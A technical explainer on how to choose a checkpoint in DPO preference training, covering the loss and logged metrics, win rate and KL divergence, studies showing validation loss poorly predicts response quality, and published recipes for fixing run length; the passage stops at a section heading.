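# Choosing a checkpoint in DPO training when the validation loss keeps improving

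## What a DPO run measures while it trains

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one somebody preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs, using a classification loss.

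A DPO run usually lasts hundreds or thousands of weight updates, and the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The developer has to keep one, and the last is not always the best, because the quality of the model's responses can peak partway through. The most readily available measure for choosing is the loss on pairs held out of training, but it can keep falling after response quality peaks.

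### From the fine-tuned model to the preference pairs

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a large body of text, then teach it to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Preference training with DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) followed this common recipe with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training each on a public set of demonstrations and then on a companion set of preference pairs. DPO updates one copy of the SFT checkpoint and keeps a second copy frozen as the reference model, against which the change is measured.

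In the standard DPO procedure, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. In practice developers would rather reuse public data, and in two of the three original experiments the pairs came from models other than the one being trained. For a film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions from their own SFT model for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences that another team had gathered on the output of a different, similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from a large, unidentified model. No SFT model existed for the dialogue data, so they made one by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on only the chosen responses.

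### The loss and the logged quantities

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so it is negative and becomes more negative as the response gets longer. The model in training assigns probability π(y|x) to response y after prompt x, and the reference model assigns it π₀(y|x). The log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by a coefficient β.

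The word "reward" comes from the derivation. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward r(x, y) minus β times its divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a single pair is then

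L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries; the grid that Mahadik and colleagues ran at every model size had 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, defines the metrics used here. The training loss is the average of L over the pairs processed since the last log entry, and the validation loss is the same average over pairs kept out of training. The chosen reward and the rejected reward are the mean implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The reward margin is the chosen reward minus the rejected reward. The preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen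 response has the higher implicit reward.

To see how the quantities move together, suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the chosen response and −110 to the rejected one, and β is 0.1.

| Quantity | Step 0 | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −120 | −118 | −130 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −110 | −114 | −150 |
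| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −4 | −40 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Counts towards preference accuracy | no (tie) | yes | yes |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.049 |

At step 0 the model in training is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero for every pair. The margin is therefore zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is −log ½ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every standard DPO run starts at this loss on both training and validation pairs. A first loss well away from 0.693 usually means that the reference model is not the model the run started from, or that the log-probabilities are being computed incorrectly.

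At the early checkpoint the pair already counts as correct, although the model still makes the rejected response about 55 times as likely as the chosen one (a gap of 4 in log-probability). This is because preference accuracy measures change relative to the reference model, which favoured the rejected response even more strongly. The late checkpoint has a far lower loss, but its chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which widened because the rejected response's log-probability fell further than the chosen one's. According to Hugging Face's manual, DPO typically widens this gap by suppressing rejected responses more than by raising chosen ones.

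The loss also weighs pairs differently from the accuracy. A pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, as much as about 63 pairs with a margin of +3, so a few badly misordered pairs can keep the average loss high while barely lowering the accuracy. The loss never reaches zero, and widening the margin of a correctly ordered pair still lowers it, but by less and less. The pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at step 0 in the example and 0.05 at the late checkpoint. The scale of the loss also depends on β. With β at 0.01, the late checkpoint's log-probabilities would give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. Losses are therefore comparable between checkpoints of one run, where β is fixed, but not between runs with different β.

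A real log looks much like the first two columns. The example in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning service, comes from about 8% of the way through a run. It has a chosen reward of 0.054, a rejected reward of 0.032 and a loss of 0.684, just under ln 2. The printed margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of the difference between the two rewards. If all the figures cover the same pairs, the loss cannot have been computed from that margin, because pairs with so small an average margin cannot have an average loss below 0.692. The code probably multiplied by β one time too many. The printed margin doesn't affect training, but anyone who plans to stop a run at a given margin should first check how it is scaled.

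### Measuring text that the checkpoint writes itself

All of these logged quantities are computed on responses that somebody else wrote. The trainer runs each response through the model and records its probability, without generating any text. The metrics therefore take little compute, but they cover only two of the many possible responses to each prompt, and the model may by now be very unlikely to produce either of them.

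Win rate is the usual measure of what a checkpoint actually writes. Let the checkpoint respond to a prompt, put its response y beside a comparison response y′ from a source q, and have a judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) pick the better one. Averaged over prompts and samples,

win rate = E over x, y ~ π(·|x), y′ ~ q(·|x) of P(y beats y′ | x)

and in practice the estimate is a plain fraction: the checkpoint that wins on 118 of 200 prompts has a win rate of 59%. The figure belongs to the whole arrangement of judge, comparison and sampling settings. In the original DPO experiments GPT-4 was the judge and human-written summaries were the comparison on the Reddit task, and DPO won about 61% of the time at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable next token. The same model at another temperature, or against a stronger opponent, has another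 win rate.

There is a theoretical case for prioritizing win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for an evaluation. First, with the prompt and both responses fixed, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, over many prompts, each case must count in proportion to how often it occurs, including how often the model produces that response. They proved that only win rate meets both conditions, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second because it gives full weight to responses that the model might almost never write. The theorem doesn't specify which judge or opponent to use, and a win rate under a biased judge meets the conditions only for that judge's preferences.

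The other measurement on generated text is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the reference model, which shows how far the checkpoint has moved, for better or worse:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E over x, y ~ π(·|x) of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The KL is measured in nats because its logarithm is natural. A KL of 10 nats means that the checkpoint's responses are, on geometric average, e^10 (about 22,000) times as probable under the checkpoint as under the reference model. Developers estimate the KL from samples. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues did this every 100 training steps. They also computed the average score from the sentiment classifier that had ranked the pairs, so that they could plot this score, the true reward, against the KL.

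The formula contains the same log-ratio as the implicit reward, but KL(π ‖ π₀) averages it over the checkpoint's own responses and is never negative. The chosen reward averages it over the dataset's chosen responses and is often negative. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that when SFT used those same chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference model, so the chosen reward divided by β is roughly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. In that case, the chosen reward shows how much probability the checkpoint has moved away from text like the reference model's, but doesn't directly show where that probability went.

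### Stopping during the run and choosing afterwards

With 60,000 pairs and 64 pairs per update, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 940 updates. A developer who saves every 100 updates ends the epoch with nine intermediate checkpoints and a final one. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the options in the general training code that the DPO trainer builds on: save at a fixed interval and keep every checkpoint, keep only the most recent few, or save only when a named metric improves. The last option saves disk space, since the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. But the developer must choose the metric before the run begins, because checkpoints that are better only by another metric are not saved.

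These settings involve two different decisions: when to end the run and which checkpoint to keep. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates them for ordinary classifiers. In post-hoc selection, training runs to a length fixed beforehand, and the developer then picks the best of all the checkpoints by a validation criterion. In patience-based early stopping, training ends once the criterion has gone a set number of epochs (the patience) without improving, and the developer keeps the best checkpoint up to that point. Early stopping saves computation, but the developer never sees how later checkpoints would have performed. If the patience equals the full length of the run, the two procedures are the same.

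A criterion that works well for choosing a checkpoint after training may work badly for deciding when to stop. Across 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, Apicella and colleagues found no criterion that was best everywhere. Choosing a checkpoint afterwards by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. Using the same metric to stop training as well could do markedly worse. One plausible reason is that accuracy changes in jumps and can stay flat for many epochs, so a patience rule stops training too early. The study used small networks and image classifiers, so its numbers do not carry over to DPO, but preference accuracy on a few hundred held-out pairs also changes in jumps.

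Developers naturally start by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a habit from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the loss is closer to what they want to measure. The trainer can compute it at every evaluation with one pass over the held-out pairs, without generating text or running a judge. In most supervised learning it also detects overfitting, because it rises when the model begins to memorise its training data. For SFT, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses two baselines that any other rule has to beat, selecting by validation loss and keeping the final checkpoint. A rule can beat the first and still lose to the second. The validation loss in SFT is the negative log-probability of good answers, which is close to what the developer wants the model to write. In DPO it measures how well the model separates two given answers,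 and Mahadik and colleagues found it an unreliable guide even to the choice of learning rate and β.

When the validation loss keeps falling through the last evaluation, the patience rule never triggers and both baselines pick the final checkpoint. Any reason for keeping an earlier checkpoint then has to come from another measurement.

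## When validation loss and sampled quality part ways, and why

In some DPO runs, the sampled responses are best early in training and then get worse, but the validation loss doesn't show the decline. In others, the loss seems to reach its minimum before the responses are at their best, so a developer who stops there misses later improvements. Both can happen because the loss measures how a model ranks stored responses, and models that rank them equally well can write very different text.

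### Quality that peaks early in the first epoch

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tracked the quality of sampled text within single DPO runs to study overoptimization, which is further training that improves the training objective while true quality falls. In RLHF, this happens when the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. There is no separate reward model in DPO, so it was unclear whether DPO would have the same problem.

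The experiments used Reddit summaries and Pythia, an open family of language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on the summarization data, each model trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs. The team compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply other functions to the same reward margin m:

- DPO: −log σ(m)
- IPO: (m − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

The team tested all 63 combinations of three methods, three model sizes and seven values of β, evaluating the final model and four intermediate checkpoints for each. GPT-4 Turbo compared each checkpoint's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

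With a low β, which only weakly penalizes moving away from the reference model, most runs had their highest win rate within the first 25% of the epoch. After that, the win rate fell while the KL divergence from the reference model kept rising. At 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, and learning rate warmup took the first 150, so these runs peaked soon after warmup ended. The timing of the peak is approximate because each run had so few checkpoints.

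The decline depended on model size and method. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less affected. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO or SLiC. In a smaller replication with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset, win rates under DPO and SLiC again rose and then fell as the KL grew.

The team also plotted held-out loss against win rate and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC, in contrast to supervised training. Preference accuracy was no more closely related to win rate than loss was.

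This plot combines runs with different β, whose losses aren't on the same scale, so a relationship that holds within each run could disappear in the combined plot. The win rates are also noisy, with a standard error of about three percentage points on 256 prompts. The study doesn't show the loss and win-rate curves of a single run side by side, so we can only infer that the loss kept falling after the win rate peaked. That inference is reasonable for runs that saw each pair only once.

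### Picking the run with the lowest loss

Mahadik and colleagues tested validation loss more directly, and on newer models, by picking the run with the lowest loss and checking how good it was. They trained 70 DPO runs across their five Qwen3 sizes, 10 to 18 per size, with different learning rates and values of β. Each run made one pass over 258,622 pairs in about 2,031 updates, and they computed its loss once, after training, on 1,300 held-out pairs.

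They then scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges the tested model's responses. The other seven are static benchmarks with fixed criteria, such as the right answer to a science question or a maths problem. Because the benchmarks use different scales, the team converted each score into standard deviations above or below the average for that model size, then took the mean.

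Their measure of a bad choice is normalised regret:

regret = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

Suppose the best run at some size has a combined score of 1.2, the worst has −1.3, and the run with the lowest loss has 0.2. The regret is then 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. Regret ranges from 0 for choosing the best run to 1 for choosing the worst. If the scores were evenly spread, picking a run at random would give 0.5 on average.

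The table shows the results of this grid and of an earlier search by the same team. The rank correlation is 1 when ranking the runs by loss, lowest first, gives the same order as ranking them by benchmark score. It is 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Static benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid: mean regret of the lowest-loss run | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
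| Main grid: rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earlier search: mean regret of the lowest-loss run | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Earlier search: mean rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In the main grid, choosing by validation loss was about as good as choosing at random. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the run with the lowest validation loss was the worst of the ten on the chat benchmarks. The runs can differ widely in quality. At 4 billion parameters, the best run would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst runs scored below the SFT checkpoint they started from.

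Different values of β could explain some of the mismatch, so Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the learning rates separately for each one. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations with the score on all benchmarks were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. Holding β fixed made the loss a much better guide for the 14-billion-parameter model, where the correlation had been 0.05 before, and a worse one for the smallest model. These figures are rough because each comparison covers only a few learning rates, with one training run apiece.

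In the earlier search, an algorithm tried 20 combinations of learning rate and β at each model size, using previous results to look for a lower validation loss. The lowest-loss trial did fairly well on the static benchmarks but much less well on chat. At 4 billion parameters, it ranked first of 19 trials on the static benchmarks and 16th on the chat benchmarks.

A plausible reason for the difference is that five of the seven static benchmarks, like the DPO loss, compare the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, without having it generate text. But the main grid doesn't show the same advantage for static benchmarks. The search used differently trained SFT checkpoints and a different range of settings than the main grid, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

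All these results compare finished runs with different settings. When a developer chooses among the checkpoints of one run, the learning rate and β are fixed, and the loss might be a better or worse guide in that case. The main grid can't show which, because the team computed the loss only after training.

The team ran the benchmarks on checkpoints every 200 updates to test whether the ranking of the runs partway through training predicts the final ranking. The ranking after 600 updates predicted it fairly well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 depending on model size. These correlations don't show whether quality peaked early, because the ranking could stay the same whether every run improved to the end or every run got worse after its midpoint. Other researchers can look for early peaks in the public benchmark scores for these checkpoints, but they can't add the missing validation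 losses without retraining the models, because the weights aren't public.

### A loss minimum away from the best checkpoint

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a higher validation loss went with better responses. It proposes PEPO, an alternative to DPO that trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which they all assign high probability. Ordinary DPO was one of the baselines.

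The team started from SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B, and from Yi 34B. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and one of the others as the rejected response. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

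Barla and colleagues' runs lasted several epochs, unlike those in the other two studies. With every base model they tried, DPO's win rate against the initial model on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose for the first few epochs and then fell considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses corresponded to better win rates.

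The most likely explanation is that the validation loss reached its minimum first and was already rising while the responses were still improving. Validation loss often starts rising early when a model trains repeatedly on the same data, and here the win rate rose for several epochs. It is also possible that the win rate peaked before the loss reached its minimum, since the loss at that peak would also have been above the minimum. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss is a mistake in both cases, because the developer stops too early in the first and too late in the second.

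A developer can save checkpoints and judge their responses afterwards, or during the run if there is enough computing power. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that early stopping can't solve the problem because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. They were also arguing for a method that doesn't need early stopping, but their evidence against the loss as a selection rule doesn't depend on that argument.

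The three studies differ in several ways that could affect where the loss and the quality reach their best values:

| Study | Passes over the data | When sampled quality was best | Validation loss as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | One | In the first quarter of the epoch, with low β | Little or no relationship with win rate |
| Mahadik and colleagues | One | Not analysed | About as good as a random choice between runs |
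| Barla and colleagues | Several | After the first few epochs | Minimum at the wrong checkpoint, probably too early |

The most obvious possible explanation for the studies' different results is the number of passes over the training data. In a single pass the model has little chance to memorise pairs, so the validation loss tends to keep falling, whereas over several passes it can start to rise. But the studies also used different models, datasets, judges and training methods, and none varied the number of passes alone, so this explanation is untested.

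### An example with three responses

A small example shows how the loss can fall while the responses get worse. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with quality scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one pair, with A chosen and B rejected, so neither has been compared with C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2, and β is 1.

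Because A and B start out equally likely, the reward margin is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The table shows three checkpoints of one run and a different model for comparison. The win rate is against the reference model, with a judge that always picks the higher-quality response and breaks ties at random.

| | Step 0 | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint | Comparison model |
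|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Probability of A ÷ probability of B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Expected quality | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.315 | 0.945 |
| Win rate | 50% | 61% | 32% | 76% |

Up to the second checkpoint, A becomes more likely, B and C become less likely, the loss falls and the quality rises. Between the second and the third checkpoint, A loses half its probability and B loses nine tenths. The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 2 to 10, so the loss falls again. But the probability that A and B lose goes to C, the worst response, so expected quality drops to about half of what it was at the start.

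The comparison model has the same ratio between A and B as the third checkpoint, and therefore exactly the same loss, but its expected quality is three times as high. A developer looking only at the loss couldn't tell the two models apart.

### Responses that the pairs leave unconstrained

A prompt has a vast number of possible responses, and the dataset usually contains two of them. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO loss as under-constrained for this reason. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios in each pair, so a model can keep these differences the same while moving probability to responses that appear in no pair.

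They prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many models reach the minimum of the loss while giving probability to unseen responses. Their simplest example uses contradictory labels. Suppose one annotator preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. The loss is then lowest when the trained model also gives them equal probability. This is true of a model that splits all its probability equally between A and B, and of one that puts almost everything on C and splits the tiny remainder equally between A and B. Both have an average loss of 0.693, but with the quality scores above, the first has an expected quality of 0.75 and the second close to 0.

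Contradictory labels simplify the example because they give the loss a minimum that a model can reach. With a single uncontradicted pair, the loss has no such minimum, but it constrains the probability of C just as little, as the third checkpoint and the comparison model show.

Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature language model to test whether training moves probability to unseen responses. It chose from three options three times in a row, so there were only 27 possible sequences and they could track the probability of each. They trained it on three example sequences and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single preference pair. A substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and the probability of the two sequences in the pair often fell during training.

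The DPO results varied a lot between repetitions, and in some of them the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. The experiment also deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. It shows that DPO can push probability onto unseen responses even in a setup without the complications of a large model, but it doesn't show how much this happens in normal training.

In a real language model, responses share the same weights, so every update that changes the probabilities of one pair also changes those of many other responses. This often helps, since a model that learns to prefer accurate summaries in the pairs should also write more accurate summaries of new posts. But it can learn a simpler pattern instead. If the chosen summaries tend to be longer, the model may increase the probability of summaries much longer than any that annotators compared.

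Rafailov and colleagues tested this by sampling responses from their checkpoints and measuring how well length alone predicted the log-ratio. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. They hypothesize that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features of the data. Length can't fully explain the fall in quality, though. Adding a length penalty to DPO didn't prevent overoptimization, and length predicted the log-ratio better in the runs that stayed close to the reference model, where overoptimization is milder.

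The model can go further wrong when β is low, because it has to change its probabilities much more for the same reduction in loss, and the probabilities of unseen responses can change with them. For example, a margin of 1 requires a difference of 2 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.5, but a difference of 100 when β is 0.01.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a second effect of β, based on a token-level analysis of DPO. The trained model implicitly gives every unfinished response a value, which depends on the rewards of all its possible continuations, including those that never occur in the data. Suppose two continuations are equally likely under the reference model and have implicit rewards of 1 and 0. The value of the unfinished response is log((e¹ + e⁰)/2) ≈ 0.62 when β is 1. It is 0.1 × log((e¹⁰ + e⁰)/2) ≈ 0.93 when β is 0.1, which is close to the reward of the better continuation alone.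 If that reward of 1 is a mistake about an unseen continuation, a low β passes most of the mistake on to the tokens before it. This argument is theoretical, and no experiment in the study separates this effect from the first one.

Including the missing responses in the data helps, but no dataset can cover every response that a model might start to write. If the dataset in the example also had a pair in which B was chosen over C, the average loss over the two pairs would be 0.693 at step 0, 0.458 at the second checkpoint and 1.958 at the third. The third checkpoint would then clearly be the worst by loss.

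Barla and colleagues express the same problem as a condition on the data. For a single prompt, their measure of how well a dataset covers a model π is

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses and π_data(y) is the probability with which response y appears in the data. A low value means that the data contain plenty of the responses that the model writes. If A and B each make up half of the data in the example, a model that always writes A has a value of 1/0.5 = 2. For a model that always writes C, the value is infinite.

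The theoretical guarantees for DPO depend on how poorly the training data covers a model's responses, taking the worst case over all possible models. Guarantees for more cautious methods such as PEPO depend only on coverage for the good model one hopes to find. In a simulation with three possible responses, the best response made up 93% of the data and the others 4% and 3%. The coverage measure, where higher is worse, is about 1.1 for a model that always chooses the best response and about 33 in the worst case. PEPO outperformed DPO there, as the theory predicts. These proofs only limit how badly a method can do, so they don't show that a particular DPO run will go wrong. PEPO's guarantee also applies only to cases with a limited list of prompts and responses.

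### Lower loss without more wins

Zhang and Ranganath say a training objective has win-rate correspondence if a model that does better on it than another model always has the higher win rate too. They show that DPO lacks this property for two separate reasons, so a lower DPO loss does not have to mean a higher win rate.

The first reason is that validation loss is measured only on stored responses. A change to the model can improve its ranking of a stored pair while also making it more likely to write bad responses that the pairs don't cover. This happens at the third checkpoint in the example. Taking the pairs from the initial model's responses isn't enough to prevent this, because the model's responses change as it trains.

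The second reason would remain even if developers collected new pairs throughout training, always using the current model's responses. The DPO loss measures how well the model predicts which response wins, regardless of whether the model wrote it. If the third checkpoint writes A and its opponent writes B, the checkpoint wins the comparison, and the loss for the pair is 0.095. If the two responses were swapped, the checkpoint would lose the comparison, but the loss would still be 0.095 because it correctly ranks A above B.

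DPO's derivation penalises divergence from the reference model as well as rewarding a higher win rate, so a lower loss might reflect an improvement in only one of them. Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss can fall even when both get worse. In the example, the third checkpoint has a lower loss than the second, but the win rate falls from 61% to 32% and the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.09 to 0.65 nats.

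Results of this kind prove that the loss can mislead, but experiments are needed to show how often it does, and there is still little evidence for checkpoints within a single run. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with methods that directly optimise a form of win rate, a family that includes RLHF. Across 72 combinations of dataset and settings, a better training loss correlated with a higher win rate on test prompts, and the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss is therefore informative for those methods even when the settings differ, which suggests that DPO's loss misleads because of what it measures.

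### Why the loss can rise while responses improve

Quality can fall along with the loss because of unseen responses. Disagreement between annotators can instead make the loss rise while the responses are still getting better.

Return to the three responses, and suppose that only 70% of annotators prefer A to B. The one training pair still says that A is better, so training keeps widening the margin. But in a large set of held-out comparisons between A and B, 30% of the labels point the other way. With margin m, the average validation loss is

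0.7 × (−log σ(m)) + 0.3 × (−log σ(−m))

If 70% of labels prefer response A to response B, the average DPO validation loss on that pair is lowest when the model's implied preference for A is also 70%, which happens at a margin of about 0.85. Raising the margin further increases the loss on the labels that prefer B by more than it reduces the loss on those that prefer A.

The validation loss is 0.693 at step 0 and 0.613 at the second checkpoint. Suppose the run continues to the comparison model, which assigns A a probability of 0.9. The validation loss rises to 0.786, higher than at the start, although expected quality has gone up from 0.75 to 0.945. A developer who chose by validation loss would keep the second checkpoint instead of the better, later one.

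The results of Barla and colleagues would fit this account if the loss did reach its minimum first. Over several epochs, a model can widen its margins on training pairs far beyond what the held-out labels support. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, and some of the paired answers are probably close in quality, so many labels could easily have been reversed. The team didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the later fall in win rate. The movement of probability to unseen responses is the better candidate for explaining that fall.

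A rising validation loss is therefore no more reliable than a falling one. With the same 30% of labels reversed, the third checkpoint in the table has the same margin as the comparison model and so the same validation loss, 0.786, but its expected quality is only 0.315. Stopping somewhat before or after the loss minimum doesn't solve the problem either, because the best checkpoint can be on either side. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers who use DPO to choose checkpoints by a metric other than the loss.

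## Fixing the length of the run in advance

The most common way to choose a DPO checkpoint is to fix the length of the run in advance, usually at one to three epochs, and keep the last checkpoint. The developer takes the length from an existing recipe, so they don't have to compare checkpoints. How well this works depends on how that length was originally chosen and on how closely the new run resembles the one in the recipe.

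### Published recipes

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open chat models, directly tests the number of epochs. The developers trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with various settings and averaged the scores over a suite of benchmarks. They got the best results from length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by β. The SFT checkpoint averaged 55.7. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one epoch of length-normalised DPO raised the average to 57.3, while three epochs lowered it to 53.4.

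At a fifth of that learning rate, though, three epochs gave 56.1, so the right number of epochs depends on the learning rate. An older choice, standard DPO with β at 0.1, scored 55.2 after three epochs. The team lists no one-epoch run with those settings, so it isn't clear whether the length of the run or the loss caused the low score.

*Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of open models, keeps the single epoch but varies the number of preference pairs. The team found that benchmark scores didn't keep rising as they added pairs, so they tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. They connect this with early stopping, but they train a complete run for each dataset size rather than taking a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run. After narrowing the candidates by benchmark score, they also read the models' answers to a set of test questions.

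Tülu 3 reports more success with larger datasets, as long as the prompts were new. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing up more responses to the same prompts hardly changed the average score and slightly lowered scores on three benchmarks. Adding pairs from old prompts may be more like training for extra epochs than adding new data.

Other recipes fix the length and tune the remaining settings. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports a search over learning rates and batch sizes for a one-epoch run. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), every run lasts 1,000 updates, and the researchers chose the learning rate and β by average score on a separate set of benchmarks. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), OpenAI's tutorial for its fine-tuning service, uses two epochs on 400 synthetic pairs as a demonstration.

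| Recipe | Pairs | Length | Pairs per update | β | Learning rate | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 271,409 | 1 epoch | 128 | 5 (normalised) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | One epoch beat three on benchmarks |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | 334,302 | 1 epoch | 128 | 5 (normalised) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | The same test |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Up to 200,000 | 1 epoch | – | – | Tuned | Number of pairs tuned on benchmarks |
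| *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* | – | 1 epoch | 128 | 5 (normalised) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Not part of the search |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 128,000 seen | 1,000 updates | 128 | Tuned (normalised) | Tuned | Fixed beforehand |
| OpenAI | 400 | 2 epochs | 8 | 0.1 | Service default | Demonstration only |

Normalised values of β aren't comparable with ordinary ones. On a 250-token response, a normalised β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.02, because normalisation divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens (5/250 = 0.02).

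### How many updates are in an epoch

The amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset and of the batch:

updates = pairs ÷ pairs per update × epochs

OpenAI's tutorial uses 400 pairs at 8 per update, which gives 50 updates per epoch and 100 in total. The 8B Tülu 3 model trained for one epoch on 271,409 pairs at 128 per update, or about 2,120 updates. An epoch can be long even when the dataset is small. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a DPO experiment with 24,000 pairs at 8 per update, which takes 3,000 updates per epoch.

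Counting updates also helps explain why the Tülu 3 team's test could carry over to their final run. The trials used 32 pairs per update, so one epoch of about 64,000 pairs took roughly 2,000 updates and three epochs took 6,000. The final 8B run had four times as many pairs and used four times as many per update, so it took about as many updates as the better trial, at the same learning rate.

By the same calculation, the 258,622 training pairs in the study by Mahadik and colleagues should give 2,021 updates, but the main runs lasted about 2,031. That is the number for all 259,922 pairs, including the 1,300 set aside for validation. This may be an error in the description. If the runs did train on the validation pairs, the reported validation losses are probably a little too low.

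### Reusing a recipe on another model or dataset

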